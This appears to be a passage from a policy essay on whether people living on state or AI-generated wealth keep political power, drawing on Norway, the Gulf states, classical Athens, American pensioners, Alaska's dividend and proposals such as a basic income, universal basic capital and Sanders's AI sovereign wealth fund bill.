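Norway found large quantities of oil in 1969 and is still a democracy. The economist Steinar Holden, whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes, points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. It also had strong parties and trade unions, and a tax system that reached nearly everybody. When the oil money came, voters and parliament decided what to do with it. They put most of it into a state-owned investment fund, now worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian.

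Caselli and Tesei contrast three oil producers in *Resource windfalls, political regimes*. Venezuela has moved between democracy and autocracy roughly as the oil price changed, and Nigeria has had nine successful coups since independence, but Norway has stayed democratic whatever the oil price.

Discussions of AI often cite Norway as a hopeful example, because countries such as the United States would also have elections and tax offices in place before the new wealth arrived. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can share out a windfall without losing control of it, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a government no longer needs its people. Oil provides only about 30 per cent of Norway's state revenue, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Norwegians still do most of the country's work, pay heavy taxes on their wages and could halt the economy by striking, so Norway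 never lost the conditions that AI would remove according to premise 4.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Writers on AI often treat all oil states as the same warning. *Position*, the paper on taxing AI use, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that rely on oil instead of their citizens' labour, and says that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty". This is wrong about Saudi and Omani citizens, although many of the foreigners who work for them are poor. The mistake matters because people who are poor need a different remedy from people who are comfortable but have no political power. If AI left people as poor as many are in Equatorial Guinea, a tax that funds generous benefits would help them, but it would not give a vote to people who already had such benefits, as Saudi citizens do.

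The Gulf monarchies are the better comparison for a future of abundance. They show that rulers can keep most citizens comfortable and politically weak for at least two generations. However, apart from Kuwaitis and, briefly, Bahrainis, most Gulf citizens had never elected a parliament with real power. Oil helped their rulers stay in power, whereas AI would have to undo existing democracies.

The Gulf states have also always depended more on human labor than an automated economy might. Foreign workers build their houses, clean their streets and run many of their hospitals. These workers have some leverage, since the economy would stop without them, but employers and governments can usually have them deported. Even poorer Saudis and Kuwaitis have something to lose, because citizens rank above foreign workers. Machines would remove the need for a lower-ranking population, and nobody knows whether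 rulers would then value citizens more or less.

Gulf rulers depend on allies for protection too. An American-led coalition put Kuwait's emir back on his throne in 1991, which gave its members some influence over how he governed. Kuwait still needs such help. It and Bahrain came under Iranian attack in 2026, according to headlines collected on NewsNow's *Kuwaiti Politics*. A state with the best AI weapons might not need anyone's protection, but a weaker country that bought its AI from abroad could depend more on its supplier than Kuwait does on the United States.

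Above all, oil states need customers. Mahdavy's definition requires that the rents come from abroad, and people in other countries can afford oil because they have jobs. If AI ended wages everywhere, its owners would face the same shortage of customers as Saint-Paul's oligarchs. Customers can also buy less. When oil prices fell in the 1980s, some exporters suffered serious unrest, while others were hardly affected (Vlaskamp, 2025). Wells also run dry, and *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* reports that governments become more democratic as production falls. Drago and Laine expect no such change with AI, because it cannot run out. That seems right about the technology, but not necessarily about the profits. If several companies sold equally good AI, competition could push its price close to its running cost, leaving little rent for the companies or a government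 to collect.

The political effect of AI profits may also depend on who receives them. Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to protect authoritarian governments only after those governments took the profits from foreign firms in the 1970s. AI profits would go first to private companies, mostly in the United States and China. A government that taxed these companies lightly would not become a rentier state, but its citizens might worry more about the companies' power than the state's.

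The largest difference between oil-rich states and states with advanced AI may be in policing. In 2011 the Saudi king had to rely on the people he hired at the Interior Ministry to obey orders. A government with automated surveillance and weapons would have less reason to fear the crowds that the spending was meant to calm.

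## Provided-for citizens who kept their power: Athens and modern pensioners

Most Gulf citizens never had much political power to lose, so their case cannot show whether state support takes power away. A better test is people who received substantial support from the state and kept a strong say in government. The citizens of classical Athens are the best ancient example, and retired Americans are a well-studied modern one.

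### Pay for citizens in Athens

Athenian democracy dates from 508 BC. An assembly open to adult male citizens decided on laws, wars and public spending, and large juries of ordinary citizens tried both political and private cases. In the mid-fifth century Pericles, the leading politician, introduced pay for jurors. By the 420s they received 3 obols a day, about half of what a skilled builder earned.

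Athenians did not pay people to attend the assembly until after 403 BC. According to *The Athenian Constitution*, by Aristotle or possibly one of his students, they refused to at first, but too few people came to the meetings. After trying other ways to raise attendance, they accepted a proposal by a politician called Agyrrhius to pay 1 obol. A rival raised it to 2 obols, and Agyrrhius then raised it to 3. By the 320s, attendees received 6 obols for an ordinary meeting and 9 for each of the year's ten principal meetings. Members of the Council of Five Hundred, which prepared the assembly's business, received 5 obols a day.

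Wages had also gone up by then, and a building labourer at Eleusis, near Athens, earned 9 obols a day. A man who attended all 40 assembly meetings in a year would have earned 45 drachmas, as much as the labourer earned in 30 days. The courts met more often, but jury pay was still 3 obols, and volunteers could not count on getting a seat. *The Rates of Jury Pay and Assembly Pay in Fourth-Century Athens* (2021) cites the writer Xenophon, who thought 3 obols a day enough to maintain a citizen. Public pay could therefore feed a man on the days he served, but it did not replace a job, and most citizens went on working as farmers, craftsmen or traders.

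The same article puts the cost of assembly pay at 20 talents in 390 BC and 45 talents by the 320s (a talent was 6,000 drachmas). Both estimates assume that 6,000 of about 30,000 citizens attended each meeting. Historians infer this attendance partly from the quorum for certain votes, so the true number could be quite different, but few modern democracies get a fifth of their citizens to any political meeting.

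Athenians paid their magistrates too, at least in the fifth century. Ancient writers do not mention this pay continuing in the fourth, and the historian Mogens Herman Hansen has long argued from their silence that it stopped. Pritchard (2014), in *The Public Payment of Magistrates in Fourth-Century Athens*, argues that it continued.

Some payments required no service. People who owned less than 300 drachmas and were too disabled to work could receive 2 obols a day after the Council examined them. A festival fund, usually called the theoric fund, gave citizens money at the great festivals, originally to buy theatre tickets. It later paid for public works as well.

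Athens imported much of its grain and managed the grain market rather than giving citizens a regular ration as Rome did. The assembly had to discuss the grain supply at every principal meeting. By the 320s, thirty-five officials chosen by lot checked that grain sold at a fair price and that millers and bakers charged in proportion to the price of barley and wheat. Other officials made merchants bring the city two thirds of the grain that arrived by sea.

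### The silver of Laurion

In 483 BC Athenians had to decide how to use a large profit from the state's silver mines at Laurion, south of the city. Plutarch writes in *Life of Themistocles* that they were used to dividing the mines' revenue among themselves, and Herodotus writes in *Histories* that this time they intended to take 10 drachmas each. The politician Themistocles persuaded them to spend the money on 200 warships for a war with the nearby island of Aegina.

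In Aristotle's stranger version, Themistocles refused to say what he wanted the money for and asked the people to lend one talent to each of the hundred richest Athenians. If the people liked the result, the state would bear the cost, and if not, the rich men would repay the money. Each of them built a ship. The two accounts disagree about the number of ships, and the sums are hard to reconcile. Giving 10 drachmas to each of 30,000 citizens would have cost 50 talents, enough for only 50 ships at a talent each. But both writers say that citizens could have had cash and gave it up for a fleet.

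Three years later the ships helped defeat the Persians at Salamis. Each needed about 170 oarsmen, and a man too poor to buy a heavy infantryman's armour could still row. Two hundred ships would have needed more oarsmen than Athens had citizens, so foreigners and probably some slaves rowed too. Aristotle, who was critical of the full democracy, thought sea power gave the masses confidence and led them to take more control of the government.

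This fits premise 3, since poorer citizens gained influence as Athens came to depend on them in war. But it does not explain how the democracy began. In 508 BC, long before the fleet, a Spartan king tried to put a small group in charge of Athens, and a crowd besieged him on the Acropolis until he agreed to leave. Themistocles and the voters wanted the fleet to beat Aegina, and there is no sign that they meant to make poor men more powerful. Still, the fleet gave the city a reason to listen to its oarsmen for more than a century, while the handout would have been worth perhaps two weeks' wages.

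### Why payment went with participation

Athenians voted for these payments themselves and could increase, redirect or stop them. They had to take part in government to receive most of the money, so higher pay for the assembly gave them more reason to attend and vote.

Aristotle describes an earlier ruler who used provision to keep citizens out of politics. Pisistratus, who finally made himself tyrant of Athens in about 546 BC, called the citizens to a military parade and had his men lock up their weapons while he gave a speech. He then told them to go home and look after their own affairs while he managed the state's. Later he lent money to poor farmers because, according to Aristotle, he wanted them scattered over the countryside and "moderately well off", with neither the wish nor the time for politics.

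This is pacification, though Aristotle was writing two centuries later and may have guessed at the motive. Pisistratus used work and distance, not idleness, to keep people out of politics, and he had already taken their weapons. Jury pay had the opposite effect, because it brought poorer men into the city and gave them cases to decide, including cases against politicians.

Pericles introduced jury pay to compete for popularity with his rival Cimon, who was extremely rich. Cimon left his orchards unfenced so that anyone could take fruit, and fed any man from his home district who came to the house. Pericles could not afford to match this, so he took a friend's advice and, as Aristotle roughly puts it, gave the people their own property by paying jurors from public funds. Because he sought popularity in return, the pay resembled a bargain with the people. But jurors could keep their pay under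 any leader the assembly followed, whereas people who ate at Cimon's table depended on Cimon.

Athenians also turned against politicians who offered them money. Late in the fifth century Cleophon introduced a payment of 2 obols, and Callicrates displaced him by promising a third obol. Athenians later condemned both men to death, so the payments had not secured lasting control for either of them, whatever the real charges were. Aristotle explained the sentences by saying that people generally come to hate those who have led them into something unworthy.

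Opponents of the democracy evidently thought that pay helped sustain it. When a group of oligarchs took over in 411 BC, after a disastrous war in Sicily, they planned to limit political rights to about 5,000 men and stopped pay for nearly all officials. They also had a practical reason to stop pay, since Athens was short of money for the war. The oarsmen of the fleet at Samos refused to accept the new government, which lasted about four months. The broader group that replaced it banned pay for every public office, and soon lost power to the full democracy.

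### Plato and Demosthenes on public money

Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925) contains an early version of the complaint that provision ruins people. Socrates says he hears that Pericles made the Athenians "idle, cowardly, talkative, and avaricious" by starting public fees. Callicles, the politician he is arguing with, answers that Socrates must have heard this from admirers of Sparta. Cicero also complained that the Roman dole made people idle. But when an opponent of democracy complains that citizens are too talkative, he is describing people who still take part in politics.

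The orator Demosthenes makes a more serious case, and describes pacification more plainly than Juvenal did, in *Olynthiac 3* (349 BC; trans. J. H. Vince, 1930), a speech urging the assembly to fight Philip of Macedon. He says the people once had the courage to fight and controlled the politicians. Now the politicians control the money, and the people are content with a little festival money and even give thanks for what already belongs to them. He says the politicians use these payments as bait to keep the people "tame and subservient to the whip".

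Demosthenes proposed keeping the payments but attaching them to a duty. Young men would receive the money for fighting and older men for supervising necessary work. He was therefore objecting to pay without service, and to politicians who used it to win favour. *Philippic 4*, a later speech in his name, is much more favourable to the payments. It says that no Athenian could be hard-hearted enough to resent the poor receiving them, and that the real grievance arises when politicians also target rich men's private property.

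Diverting money from the festival fund was hard. Hansen (1976), in *The Theoric Fund and the graphe paranomon against Apollodorus*, accepts an ancient report that anyone who proposed moving its money to the army risked the death penalty. In 348 BC the politician Apollodorus asked the assembly to decide whether the year's surplus should go to the fund or to the war, and apparently nobody voted against spending it on the war. An opponent challenged the decree in court, and the jury overturned it and fined Apollodorus a talent. Hansen thinks that the surplus was only part of the fund's income, so people had not offered to give up all their festival money. About ten years later Demosthenes persuaded them to put all of it into the war against Philip.

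By then it was probably too late, because Philip defeated Athens and its allies in 338 BC. Demosthenes may have been right that the payments made Athenians slow to arm. But Pritchard (2018) calculated that between 430 and 350 BC they spent far more on war than on anything else, including festivals. The publisher's description of Pritchard's *Public Spending and Democracy in Classical Athens* adds that voters fully controlled public spending and knew what each proposal would cost. This is better evidence against the claim that politicians controlled the money than against the charge of slowness, since the calculations stop just before Demosthenes spoke.

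Athenian democracy ended in 322 BC, after a failed revolt against Macedonian rule. The victorious general, Antipater, restricted political rights to the roughly 9,000 men who had at least 2,000 drachmas. Most citizens lost their vote because a foreign army defeated Athens. Until then, they had still been attending the assembly, and were receiving the highest pay for it in the city's history.

### Who paid for it

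Athenian citizens owed some of their comfort to people who had no vote. Women could not attend the assembly or sit on juries. Foreign residents paid a special tax and served in the military, but very few became citizens. Slaves dug the silver at Laurion. *How the Mines of Laurion Saved Ancient Greece* (Bressan, 2019) repeats an estimate that 20,000 of them worked there.

In the fifth century the allied cities paid as well. Athens had led them against Persia and then turned the alliance into an empire. Aristotle writes that tribute and taxes maintained more than 20,000 Athenians, including 6,000 jurors, 1,400 officials at home and abroad, and thousands of soldiers, guards and sailors. Almost all of them did something in return, but part of the money came from the allies, most of whom Athens treated harshly.

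The citizens also limited their own numbers. In 451 BC Pericles had a law passed that limited citizenship to people whose parents were both Athenian. By Aristotle's time, a man whose district had rejected him as not free-born could appeal to a court, but he could be enslaved if he lost. Kuwait's recent restrictions on citizenship are less brutal but follow a similar logic, because each new citizen has a claim on the benefits.

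However, Athens introduced assembly pay after losing its empire in 404 BC, so empire cannot have been essential to public pay. It is harder to know whether so many citizens could have spent so much time on politics without slaves. Athenian citizens were not mainly a leisured class, and their city needed them as soldiers and oarsmen. They therefore fit poorly with some writers' hope that machines might one day do the slaves' work and give everybody the leisure of an Athenian citizen.

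### American pensioners

Retired Americans depend on the state much more than Athenian jurors did. Social Security, the federal pension created in 1935, at first paid small sums to a minority of retired people. By the 1970s it covered nearly everyone and kept most recipients out of poverty. The political scientist Andrea Campbell studied its effects in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) and summarised her findings in *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens* (2012). Older people had once been the least politically active age group. By the early 1980s they voted, gave money to campaigns and contacted officials more than younger people did.

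Campbell thinks the pension contributed to this in several ways. It gave old people the time and money for politics, and Medicare, the public health insurance that began in 1965, improved their health. The pension also gave them a reason to care what the government did, and made them a recognisable group with a shared interest, which parties and campaigning organisations could recruit.

Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, found that richer pensioners were not the most active on Social Security, although richer people are usually more politically active. Time and money therefore do not fully explain pensioners' activity. The poorest two fifths of older Americans got more than 80 per cent of their income from the programme, compared with 18 per cent for the richest fifth. In a 1990 survey, poorer pensioners were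 more likely than richer ones to have contacted an official to complain about their payments. Pensioners with low or middle incomes were also more likely than the richest to say that Social Security had influenced their vote or a campaign donation.

These results come from only 235 older people, very few of whom had complained to an official, so the exact pattern is uncertain. Other surveys are consistent with them. In 1981, 81 per cent of older people said they closely followed news about Social Security, compared with 54 per cent of younger adults. In the 1996 campaign, the parties were about as likely to contact poor pensioners as rich ones, and more likely to contact those with middle incomes. Among younger adults, they contacted the rich most. About half of older Americans belonged to AARP, a large organisation for older people, although its members were richer and better educated than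 average.

Other things, such as better schooling, may also have made older people more active over those decades, but the higher activity of those who relied most on the pension is hard to explain without it. Their activity also conflicts with premise 6, which predicts that people become weaker when the state controls their income. The turnout of older Alaskans fell when their first bonus cheques arrived, but Campbell's pensioners had mostly been living on Social Security for years, which is closer to permanent provision.

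Older Americans also won political fights over their benefits. In 1981 Ronald Reagan's administration proposed cutting benefits for people who retired early and delaying cost-of-living increases. Older people sent Congress large numbers of letters, and the administration soon dropped the plan. In 2005 they helped defeat George W. Bush's attempt to move part of Social Security into private accounts. Their power had limits. In 1983, with the pension fund close to running out, Congress delayed a cost-of-living increase by six months, began taxing some benefits and gradually raised the full pension age from 65 to 67. The higher age applied only to people who had not yet retired.

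Most of this activity aimed to defend the pension. In that respect pensioners resemble the Roman crowd, which was strongest when it wanted grain. But pensioners can also vote on everything else, and do so at high rates.

### The objection from existing welfare states

Pensioners cannot strike, and the economy would continue without them, yet governments support them and fear their votes. Trammell and Ho think such groups suggest that "no law of nature" stops transfers to unproductive people from continuing indefinitely. They attribute this to rich taxpayers in effect policing one another. If one cheats, the others' taxes fund the courts that make him pay, and each knows the same would happen to him if he cheated.

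Bruenig makes the practical version of the case in an essay that *The Argument* reissued in September 2026. The magazine's introduction points out that most Americans do not have a job, since children, pensioners and full-time carers are outside the workforce. Bruenig adds that people in the United States move from work into joblessness more than 60 million times a year. In his view, governments would not need to invent anything new to deal with AI unemployment, because they already know how to tax, pay benefits and take a share of ownership. He also doubts that a few companies could capture most of the gains, because buyers can switch easily between hundreds of AI models, some of them free.

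People who don't work today have protection that a jobless population would lack. Most pensioners have children or grandchildren in work, who would have to support them if the state did not. Nearly all workers hope to grow old, so a cut to pensions threatens their future income, and the state still needs those workers. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* points out that payroll taxes fund Social Security and Medicare, so falling wages would weaken the programmes just when more people needed help.

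American welfare policy is some evidence for this reply. In 1996 Congress ended the legal entitlement to cash aid for poor families with children, and within five years the number of families receiving it had fallen by more than half. A strong job market explains part of the fall. But these parents were poorer and less organised than pensioners, and most voters never expected to need the money themselves. Not having a job is evidently not enough to bring secure support, even in a democracy that treats its pensioners well.

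Some of this protection would matter less in a society without jobs. Pensioners need the sympathy of working voters because they are a minority. If nearly everybody lived on provision, recipients would be the majority, and no party could win an election by threatening to cut their provision. As long as elections decided who governed, they might be safer than pensioners are now.

But elections might stop deciding who governed once the state no longer needed workers, and pensioners have never had to defend the vote without workers' help. Trammell and Ho see a similar weakness in their own argument. By the same reasoning, they write, robot owners might fall into a custom of giving everyone else an annual gift and keep it up because each expected it of the others. A shock or a new agreement among the rich could end the custom, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

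The objection therefore refutes the claim that living on public money makes people powerless. It is weaker against premise 4, because a country that pays some citizens not to work differs from one that can do without any of its citizens' work.

### What separates the cases

Three conditions seem to distinguish people who kept their power from people who were merely comfortable. Athenians, Norwegians and American pensioners had political rights before the state began providing for them, so they did not have to win those rights from a ruler who was already feeding them. They also had at least a share in setting the terms of the provision. Finally, the state still needed its citizens' work, taxes or military service, and in the earlier bargaining example this kind of need kept owners from taking everything.

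It also helped if people had a legal right to the provision, so that they didn't have to please a donor to keep it. They needed to be able to organise without the provider's permission. They were also safer when several providers or parties competed for their support, because they could leave one for another.

The table applies these conditions to the main cases. "Needed" means needed for work, taxes or fighting, and a question mark means the evidence is thin or historians disagree.

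| Case | Rights came first | Recipients set terms | Provider needed them | Legal right | Free to organise | Competing providers or parties | Kept their say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens under the democracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes, until defeat in 322 BC |
| Athens under Pisistratus | Partly? | No | Partly | No | No | No? | No |
| Rome, 123–49 BC | Yes | Yes | Partly? | Yes | Partly? | Yes | Until the civil wars |
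| Rome under the emperors | Yes | No | No? | Partly | No? | No | Only on a few matters |
| Greek cities under Rome | Yes | Partly | Partly? | Partly | Partly? | Yes | Mostly not? |
| American pensioners | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Norway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kuwait, 1962–2024 | Partly? | Partly | Partly? | Partly | Yes | Partly | Until 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | No? | Partly? | No | No | Never had much |

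The conditions tend to occur together, and nine cases are too few to separate their effects. Two of the Roman and Greek cases are discouraging. Citizens of the late Republic met most of the conditions and still lost their vote, because armies were more loyal to their generals than to the assemblies. In the Greek cities, rich families competed to give, but they all came from the class that controlled the councils, so a change of donor left the same class in power.

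American pensioners are the only recipients in the table who kept their influence even though the state did not need their work, and they lived in a country with more than a hundred million workers. None of the nine cases involves a whole population that kept its influence after the state stopped needing any of its members.

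## Proposals for sharing AI wealth and the control each gives citizens

If rulers no longer needed people's work, owning some of the machines might give people a new kind of leverage. Most proposals for an economy without jobs focus on paying people, and they differ widely in how much ownership comes with the money. Trammell and Ho rank the main ones by how much control over capital, such as data centres and robots, they give citizens. Gifts from the rich give the least, followed by UBI, sovereign wealth funds and universal basic capital (UBC), which gives each person income-producing assets. The most extreme version of UBC also gives people switches to turn their machines off.

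### Who could stop the payments

Under philanthropy, the owners of AI would decide each year whether to give anything, and would keep every vote in their companies. Ancient benefactors could also choose whether to give, but they at least wanted honours that only the townspeople could grant.

Under a UBI, the law would instead require the government to tax the owners and pay everyone, and the government could end the payments only by changing or breaking that law. But the owners would keep their machines and their votes in the companies. Citizens could influence the companies only through elected politicians, who can tax and regulate firms that do business in the country.

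Universal basic services would give people free housing, food and other necessities in place of cash. The government could cut these services without announcing it, by letting the housing decay or the food get worse. It could also threaten to evict critics from state housing. A hospital that treats everyone is safer in this respect, because a government would find it hard to exclude only its opponents.

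A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. It gives the state shareholder votes in addition to its power to make laws, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. However, officials cast the votes, and politicians decide how to spend the returns. Trammell and Ho note that Alaska's fund pays citizens in cash, while Norway's helps pay for public services.

Under universal basic capital (UBC), citizens would receive dividends directly and could vote at company meetings if their shares carried voting rights. To stop this income, a government would have to tax it away or take property from millions of people, which is usually harder than leaving an item out of a budget. Company boards could still decide not to pay dividends.

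According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), UBC also has an economic advantage, because its payments rise with the economy's capital stock without new legislation. Suppose a UBI and a UBC both start at $10,000 a year, and the capital stock then grows by 10 per cent annually for ten years. If people keep the same share of the capital and earn the same return on it, the UBC will pay about $26,000 a year, while the UBI will still pay $10,000 unless the government has raised it. The paper also finds that if AI drives capital's share of income towards 100 per cent, people's incomes will eventually depend only on how much capital they own.

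People might not keep their assets, though. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and managers and financiers gained control of much of Russian industry. A ban on sales would prevent this, but people could not then punish a badly run company by selling its shares.

Small shareholders also tend not to vote. Individual investors in American companies vote only about 30 per cent of their shares, and people who invest through a fund usually leave the voting to its managers. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratically run wealth fund that used its votes aggressively could therefore give citizens more real control than millions of separate shareholdings.

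Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of a powerful AI system's capacity, which they could use, sell or give away. People could then produce something for themselves even if no employer wanted them. But the company running the data centre could cut them off, so their independence would depend on it and on the courts that enforced its contracts.

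Of these proposals, only UBC with switches directly replaces the power to strike. In the earlier bargaining example, people could withhold only 1 per cent of an AI economy's output of 1,000, and their work secured them 10. If they held switches for machines that produced 20 per cent of output, they could withhold 200, and splitting the gain from cooperation equally would give them 105. The owners would keep 895, more than the 800 they would have if people turned the machines off.

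Using the switches would be much harder than this suggests. One person's machines would be too few to matter, so people would have to act together and, like strikers, give up income while they did. A government could arrest the organisers, and AI systems might find ways around the devices. Trammell and Ho offer the idea mainly to show what direct control would look like, and warn that fitting critical infrastructure with badly designed switches would carry "immense risks".

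Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would give a similar power to public institutions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he suggests that judges or a legal review panel might hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, and that the United States should ban their domestic use. Shareholders would need some protection of this kind, because a government whose automated army obeyed any order could ignore their property rights.

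The table covers only the conditions for keeping power that depend on a proposal's design. It leaves out whether people already have political rights and can organise freely, since that varies by country.

| Proposal | Who could stop the payments | Who votes on the assets | Legal right to payment | Recipients set terms | Provider needs them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors | No | No | No |
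| UBI | Government | Existing owners | Yes | Through elections | No |
| Basic services | Government | Existing owners | Yes | Through elections | No |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Government | Officials | Depends on the law | Through elections | No |
| Shares of computing power | Data-centre operator or government | Existing owners | Yes | Partly | No |
| UBC | Company boards, or a government that taxes or seizes property | Citizens, if their shares carry votes | Yes, as property | Partly | No |
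| UBC with switches | The same, at the risk of a shutdown | Citizens, if their shares carry votes | Yes, as property | Yes | Yes |

A government could also pay a generous UBI and let people buy shares with it if they wanted more security. Trammell and Ho see some reasons not to rely on this. People used to living on wages might save too little. Widespread ownership might also protect those who own nothing, as the American Founders thought widespread gun ownership would protect people's neighbours from an oppressive state. And a large fund can invest in private companies that would not deal with small investors. The argument about neighbours bears most on political power, because a person selling a few shares has no reason to consider how concentrated ownership harms everyone else.

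Poorer governments face a harder choice between paying money out to households and investing it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models several taxes on AI and robots. In its simulations, returning the revenue to households produced the lowest inequality but built up no public savings. Putting it in a fund brought more of the economy into domestic ownership but reduced inequality less in the short term. The paper leaves the choice between them to the political process.

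### Alaska's dividend

In 1976, after the discovery of a huge oil field at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into the Permanent Fund. Politicians may spend the fund's earnings but not its capital. State law set the yearly dividend by formula, and the state paid it without needing budget approval.

In 2016, with oil prices low and the state in deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend. Each resident received $1,022, as the Anchorage Daily News (2017) reported. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two veteran politicians sued for the rest.

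The plaintiffs lost in two courts, on different grounds. The lower court ruled that the legislature had to appropriate the money and that the governor could veto an appropriation, according to the Alaska Department of Law. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the state's Supreme Court relied on a ban on dedicated funds, which stops politicians from reserving state revenue in advance for one purpose. The 1976 amendment exempted deposits into the Permanent Fund from this ban, but the judges held unanimously that the exemption did not cover income drawn from the fund. They said this income was subject to "normal appropriation and veto budgetary processes", in a passage quoted by the Juneau Empire.

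Alaska's constitution guarantees that the Alaska Permanent Fund will exist, but not that it will pay residents a dividend. A future AI fund could have the same weakness if its founders protected the assets but left the dividend to ordinary politics.

Voters responded to the cuts in 2018, when Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to pay full dividends and repay the earlier cuts. But legislators would not fund this, and the state has not followed the old formula since 2016. Some supporters of the dividend wanted to use a constitutional convention to guarantee it, but about 70 per cent of voters rejected a convention in 2022.

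The dividend was $1,000 in both 1982 and 2025, although prices more than tripled in between. By 2025 the fund held over $89 billion, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of a bill in Congress, so that year's dividends cost less than 1 per cent of its value.

Alaskans may still have control of their fund despite the smaller payments. The state has no income tax, so full dividends would have meant new taxes or less money for schools and other services, and some voters probably preferred the smaller cheque. Nobody has dared to abolish the dividend. Alaska's separate monthly bonus for older people was less secure. Governor Frank Murkowski ended it with a veto in 2003, which was one of several reasons he finished third in his party's primary three years later.

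Alaskans also had wages to live on when Walker cut their dividend. A similar veto would do far more harm to people who lived entirely on an AI dividend. They would have more reason to resist it, but also more reason to avoid offending whoever held the veto power.

### Half of the AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would require companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales to pay a one-time tax by giving half of their shares to a federal fund. Companies that reached that size later would owe the tax then. A large firm with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business, so that the public received half of the AI part.

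*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office, values the fund at current share prices and proposes to pay out 5 per cent of it a year. That is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 a year for each American. Payments of that size would use up the whole annual payout, although Sanders also wants it to help pay for health care, education and housing. To give every American $1,000 a month, the amount low-income Americans received in OpenResearch's trial, the fund would have to be worth about $84 trillion.

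The press release says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses if the companies lost value. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if share prices fell by half, the yearly payment would also fall by half, to about $500.

The payments could also reduce the public's stake over time. Fast-growing technology companies often pay small dividends or none. If the AI companies paid none and the fund made the payments entirely by selling shares, it would have to sell 5 per cent of its holdings each year. After ten years its stake in each company would have fallen from half to about 30 per cent.

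An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate its seven members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Besides the chair and vice-chair, the commission would have one member each for labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. No more than four members could come from the same party. The law would require them to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the fund's finances. These goals will often conflict, and the bill's summary does not rank them.

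With half of the votes, the commission could block any measure that needed a majority of shareholder votes, but it would need support from at least one other shareholder to pass one. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, also wants the government to have equal representation at each company. Citizens would have no vote at company meetings, only their votes for the president and senators. They would also have to trust the commission to stay independent. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several agencies whom Congress had meant to protect from dismissal, at least while lawsuits over the removals continued.

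Sanders cites Norway and Alaska as precedents, and Fortune (2026) adds that Texas and New Mexico have funds that mainly pay for education. None of these funds controls an industry. Norway's fund invests in thousands of foreign companies and may not hold more than 10 per cent of the votes in any of them. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that the comparison fits poorly because AI companies are so different from the industries that usually pay for such funds. An oil fund also spreads the risk of falling oil prices, whereas Sanders's fund would have all its money in AI.

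Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, and it will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before ending in January 2027. But the general idea has supporters in both parties and in the industry. Tom's Hardware reported that Vice-President JD Vance said Trump supported giving Americans a stake in AI companies. Trump's administration had already bought a share of the chipmaker Intel.

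People in other countries would get nothing from an American fund, and few governments have large AI companies of their own to tax. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes a proposal that might help, in which companies would contribute to a country's UBC fund according to their sales there. A company could not avoid contributing by moving its headquarters, though it could stop selling in a small country that asked for too much.

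### What the companies have offered

AI companies have been willing to discuss giving up some of their gains. The summary of Sanders's bill quotes OpenAI's call for a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. In 2021 Altman proposed that large companies pay 2.5 per cent of their value each year in shares, to the benefit of every adult. He has also suggested taxing robots to fund a UBI.

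Elon Musk's "universal high income" would consist only of cash. In his essay, Amodei is open to giving people either cash or capital. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he would consider a UBI funded by taxes on the relevant companies or by a higher capital gains tax, and he also mentions universal capital accounts.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends different measures for unemployment of about 5 per cent, about 10 per cent, and an unprecedented level. At 5 per cent, it would widen eligibility for existing capital accounts and let the accounts, which can currently hold only index funds, hold stakes in AI companies. At 10 per cent, it would prioritise better unemployment insurance. It includes basic income, sovereign wealth funds and ways of sharing company equity only for unprecedented unemployment.

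The summary of Sanders's bill says that Anthropic "proposed" a national wealth fund with stakes in AI, which slightly overstates Anthropic's position. Anthropic included the idea in a survey of possible policies and said it did not know which would turn out to be best.

So far, the companies have committed much smaller sums than these plans would require. Anthropic has promised $200 million for research on economic policy and $150 million for a fellowship programme. If AI made its shareholders enormously rich, their individual gifts could be far larger. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, many of them about to become very rich, were looking for philanthropic uses for their money.

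*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that such offers cannot settle the matter, because the people affected by an economic change usually have to force a new social contract on the powerful, and the public has not yet decided what it wants from AI companies. History gives this some support, since elites rarely extended the vote without pressure or advantage to themselves. A company's offer could still be useful if it became law while workers had the power to defend it. If it remained only a promise, it would last only as long as the company's managers wanted to keep it and could afford to.

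### Shares without votes

A share can carry little or no control over the company. When the social media company Snap went public in 2017, it sold shares with no votes. At Anthropic, an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, so shareholders choose only a minority of the directors.

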